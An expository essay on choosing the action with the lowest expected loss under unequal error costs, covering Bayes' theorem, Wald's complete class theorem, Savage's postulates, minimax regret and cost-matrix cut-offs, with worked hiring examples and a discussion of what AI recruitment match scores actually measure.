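# Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss when errors cost unequally, and its use in AI-assisted accept-or-reject decisions

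## What is being decided, and what must be known first?

Employers decide which job applicants to hire, banks decide which loan applicants to lend to, and judges decide which defendants to release on bail. They must accept or reject each person before knowing how that person would turn out, and they may never find out. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and wrongly accepting someone seldom does the same amount of harm as wrongly rejecting someone. Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed in the middle of the twentieth century, deals with such choices. Its central rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. An action's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

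The rule needs probabilities, and for most of its history hiring managers had little more than intuition for estimating them. Software now scores applicants. Some programs compare CVs with job descriptions, some learn from past hiring records, and some use a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write, to assess the applicant. Whether a score can be used as the probability in the rule depends on what it measures and how accurately.

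### Two actions, two states, two errors

For each applicant, the firm has two possible actions, accept and reject. Accepting means an invitation to interview at the CV screen and a job offer at the end of the process. The applicant is in one of two states, suitable or unsuitable. "Suitable" means having the outcome the firm wants, such as performing well in the job. The firm has to define that outcome before doing anything else, because every later number refers to it. Performance comes in degrees, so using two states is a simplification that treats someone who just misses the standard like someone who does serious damage.

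The firm cannot see the state when it decides. It uses evidence, such as a CV, a test result or a model's score, to estimate the probability that the applicant is suitable. It also needs a loss for each pair of action and state, which is a number for how bad that action is if that state is true. The table of these losses is the cost matrix, and two of its four cells hold the losses from errors.

| | Applicant is suitable | Applicant is not suitable |
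|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | right acceptance | wrong acceptance (false positive) |
| **Reject** | wrong rejection (false negative) | right rejection |

"Positive" here always means suitable, but usage varies between fields. A medical test is positive when it finds the disease, and a lender may build a model in which the positive cases are the people who default. A false positive in that model is a sound borrower whom the lender turns away, which is a wrong rejection in the table above.

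The losses need not be sums of money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as other examples. He requires the table to assign a larger loss to the wrong action than to the right one in each state. If that fails for one of the two states, a single action is best for every applicant, and the firm has no reason to look at evidence. Otherwise, evidence and losses both matter, and the best action can be the one that suits the less likely state. A bank may sensibly refuse a large credit-card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be so much larger than the loss from annoying a customer. For the same reason, an employer needs to ask more than whether an applicant is probably suitable.

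### From the base rate to one applicant's probability

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are suitable. The base rate, the share of applicants who are suitable, is 20%. Before the firm reads any CVs, it gives each applicant a 20% probability of being suitable. The probability it gives a particular applicant after considering the evidence about them is the posterior probability.

Bayes' theorem connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so 200 suitable people against 800 unsuitable ones gives odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

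posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the applicant is suitable than if not. Say the firm sets a short work test, which 90% of suitable applicants pass and 30% of unsuitable ones pass too. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, about 0.43. (The figures are those of a medical test in Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), with applicants in place of patients.)

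Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 200 suitable people, 180 pass, and of the 800 unsuitable people, 240 pass. So 180 of the 420 people who pass are suitable, or 43%. A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Its likelihood ratio is 10/70, or one seventh, so the odds of suitability drop to 1 to 28 and the probability to about 0.03.

The firm needs to know how likely an applicant who passed is to be suitable. There are four unsuitable applicants for every suitable one, so even a modest pass rate among the unsuitable puts many of them among those who pass. Many people expect a much higher figure because they overlook this ratio and rely on the 90% probability that a suitable applicant passes. Psychologists call this mistake the base rate fallacy.

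The meaning of a test result therefore depends on the pool of people who took the test. If half the applicants were suitable, one who passed the same test would have a 0.75 probability of being suitable. If only one in twenty were, that probability would be about 0.14. Elkan proves a general formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. In odds form, it divides the odds by the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones. An applicant with a 0.55 probability of being suitable in a pool with a 20% base rate would have a probability of about 0.35 in a pool with a 10% base rate.

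The formula holds only if the base rate is all that has changed, which means that suitable and unsuitable people must each produce the same evidence in both pools. This is a demanding assumption for an employer, because a firm that advertises more widely may well get more unsuitable applicants, and they may also be a different sort of people with different CVs.

### A thousand applicants in five bands

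Suppose the firm now has a model that reads all 1,000 applications and sorts them into five bands, with a different probability that an applicant is suitable in each band. We assume for now that the model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 55% of the people given a probability of 0.55 turn out to be suitable. The numbers are made up, but the five bands together contain the same 200 suitable people.

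| Probability | Applicants | Suitable | Not suitable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 400 | 12 | 388 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 120 | 66 | 54 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 36 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **800** | |

The last column again follows from Bayes' theorem. The top band holds 72 of the 200 suitable applicants, or 36%, and 8 of the 800 unsuitable ones, or 1%. A suitable applicant is therefore 36 times as likely as an unsuitable one to be in that band, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. In the middle band the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of suitability for those 200 applicants stays at the base rate of 0.20.

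Even though this model's probabilities are exactly right, decisions based on them can still produce many errors. The top two bands contain 200 people, as many as there are suitable applicants, but only 138 of them are suitable. A firm that accepted those 200 and rejected everyone else would make 62 wrong acceptances and 62 wrong rejections. Whether that result is good or bad depends on how much loss each kind of error causes, and those losses change as an applicant moves through the process.

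| Decision | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Cost of a wrong rejection | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screen | 1 (a wasted interview) | 9 (a lost suitable applicant) | 1/9 |
| Job offer | 5 (a bad hire) | 1 (a lost suitable applicant) | 5 |

The cost ratio is the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. It determines the cut-off, the probability at or above which accepting is the better action. At the CV screen the cut-off can be low, because an hour or two of interviewing is a small loss compared with missing someone good. At the job offer it should be higher. An applicant with the same probability of being good may therefore deserve an interview but not an offer.

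The two rows use different units, but this doesn't affect the decision, because multiplying every loss in a table by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged. The rows are also consistent with each other. If losing a suitable applicant harms the firm equally at both stages, the figures imply that a bad hire does as much harm as 45 wasted interviews.

Both decisions use the same 1,000 people and the same five bands to keep the arithmetic comparable. This is a large simplification, because in a real firm only the people who passed the interview are still candidates when the offer is due. By then the base rate is higher and the firm has more evidence about each candidate.

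Right decisions cost 0 in both settings, but setting them to 0 can be a mistake. A set of German credit records in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public dataset collection, has the same five-to-one costs as the job offer: 5 for treating a bad customer as good, 1 for treating a good customer as bad, and 0 for getting either right. Elkan objects that these costs are incoherent as accounting. A bank that refuses a loan has the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs of refusal should be equal.

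He is right about the accounting, but correcting it doesn't change which action is best. If every refusal is entered as 0, a loan that goes bad as 5 and a repaid loan as −1 (a profit), lending to a bad customer is still 5 worse than refusing, and refusing a good one is still 1 worse than lending. The zeros for correct decisions make sense if each entry is the regret, which is the loss suffered minus the loss of the best action available in that state. The firm also pays to interview a suitable applicant, but the regret is zero because it would still have chosen that interview. Since the entries are regrets, the firm can't expect their total to match its bank balance.

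### What a match score may stand for

The model in the example gives the probability that an applicant is suitable. Recruitment software more often gives a "match score", which may measure how closely a CV resembles the job description, how likely the candidate is to respond, or how likely the candidate is to do the job well. The rule requires the probability of the same outcome that the cost matrix uses to assign losses. If the loss of 5 is for hiring someone who performs badly, the firm needs the probability that the candidate will perform well.

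In their review of AI in recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn against treating several distinct decisions as one "AI match score". They separate the probability that a candidate is willing to pursue a job from the probability that the candidate meets its criteria. The second probability is still not the probability of good performance, since people who meet every listed criterion sometimes do poor work.

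A similarity score is the easiest kind to distinguish from a probability. Oracle, whose software matches workers to job profiles, documents an example in which a job requires artificial intelligence and data science. A worker who has the first skill gets 1 for it. Instead of the second, the worker has only analytical thinking, which the software rates as 0.3 similar. The match score is the average, 0.65. This is not a probability, though it looks like one, because the scale runs from −1 to 1 and a probability cannot be negative.

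Scores that predict whether a candidate will respond are harder to spot. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) recommends optimising for the likelihood that a candidate gets a recruiter's message and answers it positively, partly because data on offers and acceptances may come late or not at all. Drawing on LinkedIn's older publications, Behzad, Devic and colleagues describe the resulting relevance score in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* as a blend of two estimates, whether the person is qualified and whether the person will respond. A brilliant candidate who is happy in her job could therefore get the same score as a mediocre one who is keen to move. That blend may be right for a recruiter deciding whom to contact, but it is of no use for estimating the expected loss from a bad hire.

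Sometimes the number is a probability, but it is the probability of getting the job. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a study of job recommendations, used records of past applications to turn a matching score into an estimated probability that an application succeeds. The method is sound, and a job seeker would want to know the estimate. An employer who used this estimate would be predicting employers' decisions, including their mistakes. The same limit applies to the prompt in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to rate the "probability of hiring" of freelancers for projects on a scale from 0 to 10.

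The form of a language model's answer also matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models judge 210 CVs for 14 job roles in six formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs significantly affected which one they picked. A score is therefore more useful to a firm that wants to apply a cut-off, though a score that ranks candidates correctly can still be far from a probability.

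A commercial score may mix several of these meanings. The recruitment-software company Eightfold describes its match score as a "predicted degree of match" between one candidate and one job, on a scale from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. *AI-powered talent matching*, an article by one of Eightfold's engineers, says the model learns from records of who applied, who advanced, who got the job and who thrived in it. People likely to "engage and succeed at securing the job" rank high. The article also calls the score well calibrated, but doesn't compare scores with outcomes.

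In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, two job seekers allege that the company scores applicants by their "likelihood of success" on the job. Eightfold disputes the claims, as Kulp reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026). Getting a job and succeeding in it are different events, and an employer who sees a score of 4.5 cannot tell how much it reflects each one.

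## Why choose the action with the lowest expected loss?

A firm that knows the exact probability that an applicant is suitable still needs a reason to weight its losses by that probability. The most familiar reason is that, over thousands of largely independent applications, the firm's total loss will be close to the sum of the expected losses, so choosing the action with the lowest expected loss each time keeps the total down.

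A low average loss over many decisions matters little to someone who decides only once, or whom a single bad outcome could ruin. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, retells an eighteenth-century example from Daniel Bernoulli. A poor man acquires a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but he would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli proposed averaging the money's value to its owner, now called utility, instead of the amount of money. A loss in the cost matrix is a utility with the sign reversed. A start-up that one bad hire could put out of business should therefore enter a loss for that error far larger than the wasted salary.

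Wald and Savage gave reasons to average losses even when a decision is made only once. Wald compared decision rules by how they perform in each possible state of the world, while Savage argued from the consistency of a person's preferences.

### Wald's comparison of decision rules

Wald developed his theory in papers from 1939 onwards and in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. Robbins (1951) sets out its main parts in a review of the book. A decision rule assigns an action to every piece of evidence that might turn up. Its risk in a given state is its expected loss if that state is true, and its risk function gives the risk for each state. Wald also counted the cost of gathering evidence, which the example below leaves out.

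Suppose the firm uses the same work test, which 90% of suitable applicants and 30% of unsuitable ones pass, to choose whom to interview. A wasted interview counts as a loss of 1, and missing a suitable applicant counts as a loss of 9.

| Rule | Risk if unsuitable | Risk if suitable | Average at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Interview those who pass | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
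| Interview those who fail | 0.7 | 8.1 | 2.18 |
| Interview nobody | 0 | 9 | 1.80 |

Interviewing only those who fail is worse in both states than interviewing only those who pass, so the firm can discard that rule without knowing the base rate. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The other three rules are admissible, because switching from one to another lowers the risk in one state and raises it in the other.

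To choose among the rules, the firm can average each rule's two risks, weighting each risk by the probability of its state. The rule with the lowest average is the Bayes rule for those probabilities. With a base rate of 20%, the Bayes rule is to interview those who pass.

This average covers a whole plan made before anyone takes the test, but a recruiter decides about one applicant whose result is known. Both calculations lead to the same decisions. Of 1,000 applicants, 420 pass, of whom 180 are suitable and 240 are not. Interviewing all 420 gives a total loss of 240, while rejecting them all gives 180 × 9 = 1,620. Of the 580 who fail, 20 are suitable and 560 are not, so rejecting them all gives a loss of 20 × 9 = 180, while interviewing them all gives 560. Choosing the action with the lower loss in each group gives a total of 240 + 180 = 420, or 0.42 per applicant, as in the table. The firm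 therefore gets the best plan by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss after each result.

### The complete class theorem

Wald also found a reason to average that applies when nobody knows the base rate. As Robbins states the theorem, under very general conditions, for any rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state. Statisticians call a class of rules with this property essentially complete. Hult's lecture notes define a complete class more strictly, as one that contains, for every rule outside it, a rule that does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

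With two states, a graph can show why the theorem holds. Each rule is a point, with its risk if the applicant is unsuitable on the horizontal axis and its risk if the applicant is suitable on the vertical axis. A firm may also pick between two rules by lottery, and varying the odds produces every point on the line between them. The available points therefore fill a shape without dents, here a parallelogram whose corners are the four rules in the table.

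An admissible rule must lie on the lower-left edge of the shape, since from anywhere else the firm could reduce one risk without increasing the other. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point without cutting into it. The line gives the two risks nonnegative weights, which become probabilities of the two states when scaled to add up to one. The whole shape lies on or above the line, so no other rule has a lower average risk for those probabilities. Every admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule for some base rate.

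In the example, the firm should interview nobody if the base rate is below 1/28 (about 3.6%), only those who pass if it is between 1/28 and 7/16 (about 44%), and everyone if it is higher. So a firm that interviews everyone is acting as if at least 44% of its applicants were suitable, even if it has never thought about a base rate.

The drawing relies on a finite number of states, the freedom to use lotteries, and a shape that includes its own edge. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treat the case with finitely many distributions and decisions, which covers accepting or rejecting someone who is either suitable or not. With infinitely many states, the class may have to include limits of Bayes rules. Wald's early proofs also required the set of possible distributions to be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and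 includes its own limits. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), a paper with the same title as the later book, dropped this condition for discrete data and weakened it for continuous data.

The theorem does not help in choosing the base rate. Both rules are admissible, but if 20% of applicants are suitable, interviewing everyone has an expected loss of 800 per thousand applicants, while interviewing only those who pass has an expected loss of 420. Robbins points out that in the general case, too, even the smallest essentially complete class is usually so large that the statistician needs another principle to choose from it.

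### Fixing one error rate instead

Before Wald, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had instead fixed the highest acceptable rate for one of the two errors and then made the other as rare as possible. Their 1933 lemma shows that the best way to do this is to set a threshold for the likelihood ratio and accept every case above it.

The Bayes rule also sets a threshold for the likelihood ratio, but derives it from the costs and the base rate. Write c_FP for the cost of a wrong acceptance, c_FN for the cost of a wrong rejection and π for the base rate. Accepting has the lower expected loss, or an equal one, when

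c_FP × P(unsuitable | evidence) ≤ c_FN × P(suitable | evidence)

Rearranged, this requires the posterior odds of suitability to be at least c_FP/c_FN. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds, π/(1−π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the firm should accept when

likelihood ratio ≥ c_FP(1−π) / (c_FN·π)

For the job offer in the five-band example, the threshold is 5 × 0.8 / (1 × 0.2) = 20, and only the top band, with a likelihood ratio of 36, reaches it. At the CV screen, the threshold is 1 × 0.8 / (9 × 0.2), or about 0.44, so the top three bands pass.

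Suppose the firm follows Neyman and Pearson and decides to accept no more than 8% of unsuitable applicants. It would accept the top two bands, which contain 62 of the 800 unsuitable people, or 7.75%. (It could reach exactly 8% by also admitting a few people from the middle band by lottery.) Accepting exactly those two bands has the lowest expected loss only if the cost ratio is between 0.25 and about 1.22. The actual ratios are 1/9 for an interview and 5 for an offer, so the cap is too strict for interviews and too lax for offers. The cap also doesn't depend on the base rate. If suitable applicants became rarer, the Bayes threshold would rise, but a firm with a fixed cap would keep using its old threshold.

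A firm that sets a cap still makes an implicit judgement about costs, which it cannot easily check. Savage came to see his approach as a natural development of Neyman and Pearson's, because he thought careful study of admissible rules leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

### Savage's postulates

Savage describes a decision in terms of states of the world, consequences and acts. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a man finishing an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl and risk the other five, throw it away and perhaps waste a good egg, or break it into a saucer to check it, which leaves him a saucer to wash. Similarly, an employer can do the extra work of interviewing an applicant to learn more before deciding whether to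 hire them.

Savage then lists seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts. One requires the preferences to form an order, so someone who prefers Anna to Ben and Ben to Clara must not prefer Clara to Anna. The most contested postulate comes from what he calls the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate was going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat was. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences when a particular event occurs, the choice between them must not depend on what those consequences are.

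Savage derives a person's probabilities from the bets she prefers. If she is offered a dollar for correctly guessing which of two eggs is good, and she bets on the brown one, she considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one. Another postulate ensures that her choice doesn't depend on the size of the prize. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes that she can divide the world into events as improbable as the argument needs, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, which she may consider equally likely. If she would rather bet that an applicant is suitable than that any of 204 chosen sequences will come up, but would prefer the bet on the sequences if there were 205, her probability that the applicant is suitable is about 0.2.

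Once a person's probabilities are known, her choices between lotteries can be used to measure her utilities, a method Savage took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a manager is indifferent between losing a suitable applicant for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of a bad hire and an 80% chance of no harm. She then considers a bad hire five times as bad as a lost applicant, the same cost ratio as in the job offer example. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person's choices determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities except for the zero point and unit of the scale.

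Savage describes his theory as "a code of consistency for the person applying it", not as a set of predictions about the world. A recruiter who is certain that left-handed people do bad work can satisfy every postulate of the theory and still reject good left-handed applicants.

The postulates also don't identify which belief to change when two beliefs conflict. Savage imagines someone who considers all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. Her first belief implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, which contradict her second. She could restore consistency in infinitely many ways, and only her knowledge of coins can help her pick one. The accuracy of a probability, including one supplied by a model, has to come from evidence about outcomes.

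### Rules that do without a probability

Someone with no defensible probability might look for a rule that doesn't need one. Minimax, which Wald's theory shares with the theory of games, is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Robbins reports that Wald himself went no further than calling this attitude "perhaps not unreasonable". Savage proposed applying minimax to regret instead of loss, and the rule is usually traced to his paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). (In his book he calls regret "loss", and what is here called loss "negative income".)

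The two versions can give opposite results. Say a firm has one applicant for an urgent post. If it rejects her, it pays 4 for agency cover, whether or not she is suitable. If it accepts her, it loses 5 if she is unsuitable and nothing if she is suitable.

| Action | Loss if unsuitable | Loss if suitable | Regret if unsuitable | Regret if suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
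| **Reject** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A firm that minimises its largest possible loss rejects her, because accepting could lead to a loss of 5 and rejecting to a loss of only 4. If the firm instead minimises its largest possible regret, it accepts her, since that regret is 1 for accepting and 4 for rejecting. Expected loss depends on the probability p that she is suitable. It is 5(1−p) for accepting and always 4 for rejecting, so accepting is at least as good when p is 0.2 or higher.

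Minimising the largest loss is seriously flawed because it can make evidence useless. Suppose the applicant takes the work test and the firm plans to accept her only if she passes. If she is unsuitable, the plan's expected loss is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3, which is more than the loss of 4 from simply rejecting her. Any plan that gives an unsuitable applicant some chance of acceptance also has an expected loss above 4, so the firm would reject her however good the test was. Savage gives the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. To minimise his largest loss, he must throw it away, no matter how many tests indicate that it is sound. Savage reasonably considered this absurd.

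Minimising the largest expected regret avoids this result. The same plan has an expected regret of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if the applicant is unsuitable and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 if she is suitable. Its largest expected regret is therefore 0.4, which is lower than the 1 for accepting her without a test.

The case for minimax regret is strongest when people can't agree on a probability. Savage considers a group, such as a jury, whose members share the same values but hold different beliefs. Suppose one member of a hiring panel gives the applicant a probability of 0.1 and another gives her 0.5. By the first member's figures, accepting her has an expected loss of 4.5, which is 0.5 more than rejecting her. By the second's, accepting her has an expected loss of 2.5, which is 1.5 less than rejecting her. Accepting her is the compromise, because nobody on the panel can consider it a large mistake. Savage saw drawbacks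 even here, since a view held by one member counts as much as a view held by ten, and members may misstate their probabilities to get their way.

The same arithmetic applies to one person whose data show only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, or who knows the costs only within a range. The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medicine and public policy on such grounds. When the largest regret is small, the rule guarantees a small regret without anyone having to guess the exact probability or costs.

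The rule that gives that guarantee can lead to poor decisions when people know something about how likely the outcomes are. Savage allowed choices by lottery, so the firm in the table would accept the applicant with a probability of 0.8, whatever its recruiters thought of her. He applied the rule to an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Someone following it would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though nearly everybody would have been glad to bet against it.

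Savage and Robbins both use a similar example from statistical estimation to argue against minimax. Suppose a firm wants to estimate the share of suitable people from 100,000 records and measures its loss by the squared error. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half than the observed share. If the true share is exactly one half, the observed share has an expected loss about 0.6% higher than the minimax estimate. If the true share is more than about 0.04 from one half, the observed share has the lower expected loss, often by much more than 0.6%.

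Another problem, which Herman Chernoff found, is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the firm could also cancel the project that needs the new employee, with a loss of 0 if the applicant is unsuitable and 10 if she is suitable. Accepting her would now have a regret of 5 if she is unsuitable, because cancelling would have caused no loss. Rejecting her has a regret of 4 in either state, and cancelling has a regret of up to 10. A firm that minimises the largest regret without choosing by lottery therefore switches from accepting to rejecting, even though it doesn't cancel the project. Minimising expected loss avoids this problem because an extra option doesn't change the expected losses of the others.

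Savage replied that minimax regret was only a rule of thumb for cases in which probabilities are too vague to use. By 1971 he had lost faith even in that use, and in a new preface to his book he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. His first position seems more useful for an employer. If a firm has outcome data or a well-founded base rate, it is wasteful to discard them to guard against the worst case. If it merely doubts its model's calibration, it can set a more cautious cut-off.

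### The Allais and Ellsberg objections

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the sure-thing principle with two choices between gambles. Savage represents the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets and prizes in units of $100,000.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they don't want to risk losing a sure $500,000. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is much larger. No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $2,500,000, and the second means that it is less.

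Savage admitted making both choices himself. He then noticed that tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble he takes within a pair, and that the two pairs are identical on the other eleven tickets. He concluded that his preference for gamble 4 was an error and reversed it. This reply will persuade people who consider the shared tickets irrelevant. Those who value certainty for its own sake can answer that gamble 1 offers certainty, which is lost when the tickets are considered separately. Savage accepted that anyone who still holds both preferences after careful thought must abandon or modify the principle. A firm choosing among hundreds of applicants is seldom offered a certain outcome, so the dispute has little effect on its routine decisions.

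Vague probabilities are a more common problem in hiring, and Ellsberg raised an objection based on them in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. In a second choice, they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities explains both. Minimax doesn't explain them either, because the two bets in each pair have the same worst loss and the same worst regret.

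Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict with Savage's theory, and he counted Savage himself among them. He attributed the pattern to ambiguity, meaning how little people trust the information behind a probability. Savage had already conceded that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others and that his theory can't express this. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes such behaviour as ubiquitous in the real world. That is strong evidence that the theory doesn't accurately describe how people choose, but it doesn't establish that they choose well.

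One reply uses a version with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on. But someone who may choose the colour can pick it by tossing a coin, which makes the chance of winning from the unknown urn exactly one half, whatever the mix. Ellsberg acknowledges that this strategy is possible, so his own questions don't let people choose both colour and urn. Employers can't use the strategy either, because they can't bet against an applicant.

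In hiring, a stronger reply is that avoiding ambiguity would put applicants with unfamiliar backgrounds at a disadvantage. Suppose two applicants each have a probability of 0.6 of being suitable, but the first estimate rests on hundreds of similar past hires and the second on a handful. Their expected losses are the same, so a firm following Savage treats them alike. A firm that avoids ambiguity would favour the first applicant and go on learning little about people like the second. Thin evidence is a good reason to look for more before deciding, if the firm can reasonably get it. If it can't, penalising applicants for thin evidence means turning down people who are just as likely to do well.

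### Small worlds

Savage himself recognized a further difficulty, which is that his theory, taken literally, requires a person to choose one plan for their whole life, covering every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people isolate a small problem, which he called a small world, and treat its outcomes as if they were final. For example, the cost matrix assigns a loss of 5 to a bad hire, but how bad the hire turns out to be depends on who supervises the person, how soon they leave, and much else that the matrix omits.

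The simplification is safe if whatever the table leaves out is unrelated to the states in it. Savage's example is a lottery, where the numbers drawn make no difference to what a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. He could not find a practical test for whether a simplified problem, which he called a "small world", is adequate, though he thought the danger of being misled was remote.

In hiring, the loss from rejecting a suitable applicant may depend on how many applicants are suitable. Suppose that in good years 10% are suitable and rejecting one carries a loss of 9, because replacements are scarce. In bad years 30% are suitable and the loss is only 3. If good and bad years are equally common and bring equal numbers of applicants, the base rate averages 20% and the loss averages 6. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 1.2 for rejecting a random applicant, but the correct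 figure is 0.9, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 9 in good years and 0.3 × 3 in bad ones. The averages overstate it because most suitable applicants apply in bad years, when the loss from rejecting one is smaller. Savage repairs an incomplete table by adding states, so the firm could list good and bad years separately, though it would then have more probabilities and losses to estimate.

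## Where should the cut-off lie when one error costs far more than the other?

The costs of the two errors are enough to fix the cut-off. Let p be the probability that an applicant is suitable. Accepting her causes a loss only if she is unsuitable, so the expected loss of accepting is (1−p) × c_FP. Rejecting her causes a loss only if she is suitable, so the expected loss of rejecting is p × c_FN. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

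(1−p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the firm should accept when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off is 0.5, and only then should the firm decide by asking whether an applicant is more likely suitable than not. The cut-off is 0.10 if a wrong acceptance costs one-ninth as much as a wrong rejection, and 0.833 if it costs five times as much. Near 1, a small rise in the cut-off implies a large rise in this cost ratio. A firm that raises its cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the implied ratio from 9 to 99, as if a wrong acceptance had become eleven times as costly relative to a wrong rejection.

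The formula omits the base rate because p already includes it. If suitable applicants become rarer, everyone's probability falls and fewer people reach the cut-off, but the cut-off stays the same.

### When right decisions also have losses

Correct decisions can also have losses or gains, and the full formula includes them. Elkan labels each entry of the cost matrix with two digits, the first for the action (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the second for the true state (1 for suitable, 0 for unsuitable).

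| | Suitable | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | c11 | c10 |
| **Reject** | c01 | c00 |

Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

p × c11 + (1−p) × c10 ≤ p × c01 + (1−p) × c00

Grouping the entries by state turns this into

(1−p) × (c10 − c00) ≤ p × (c01 − c11)

This is the earlier inequality with a difference in place of each cost. The first difference is how much worse it is to accept an unsuitable applicant than to reject her, and the second is how much worse it is to reject a suitable applicant than to accept her. The cut-off is therefore

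(c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11)

In *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, Perello Nieto works through an example in which a right acceptance gains 5, a right rejection gains 1, a wrong acceptance loses 1 and a wrong rejection loses 10. If gains count as negative losses, a wrong acceptance is 1 − (−1) = 2 worse than a right rejection, and a wrong rejection is 10 − (−5) = 15 worse than a right acceptance. The cut-off is therefore 2/(2 + 15), or about 0.12.

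In this notation, Elkan's requirement that the wrong action cost more than the right one means that c10 is greater than c00 and c01 is greater than c11. The formula gives strange results when these conditions fail. Suppose accepting costs 0 for a suitable applicant and 0.4 for an unsuitable one, while rejecting costs 1 for a suitable applicant and 0.5 for an unsuitable one. Accepting is then better for both kinds of applicant. The formula puts the cut-off at −0.11, and since every probability is above that, the firm should accept everyone.

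Elkan leaves the case where both conditions fail to the reader. Both differences are then negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the firm should accept the applicants whose probability is *below* the cut-off. An employer is unlikely to want that, so such a table most likely means that someone has swapped the two actions or the two states.

Many tables share the same cut-off because it depends only on the two differences. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number multiplies both differences by that number, which then cancels. Adding a constant to both entries for one state leaves their difference unchanged. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use this to reduce any table to one with zeros for right decisions. Perello Nieto's table becomes 2 for a wrong acceptance and 15 for a wrong rejection. If the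 probability that accepting an applicant is right is 0.4, the expected losses of accepting and rejecting are −1.4 and 3.4 in the original table and 1.2 and 6 in the reduced one. Accepting is better by 4.8 in both.

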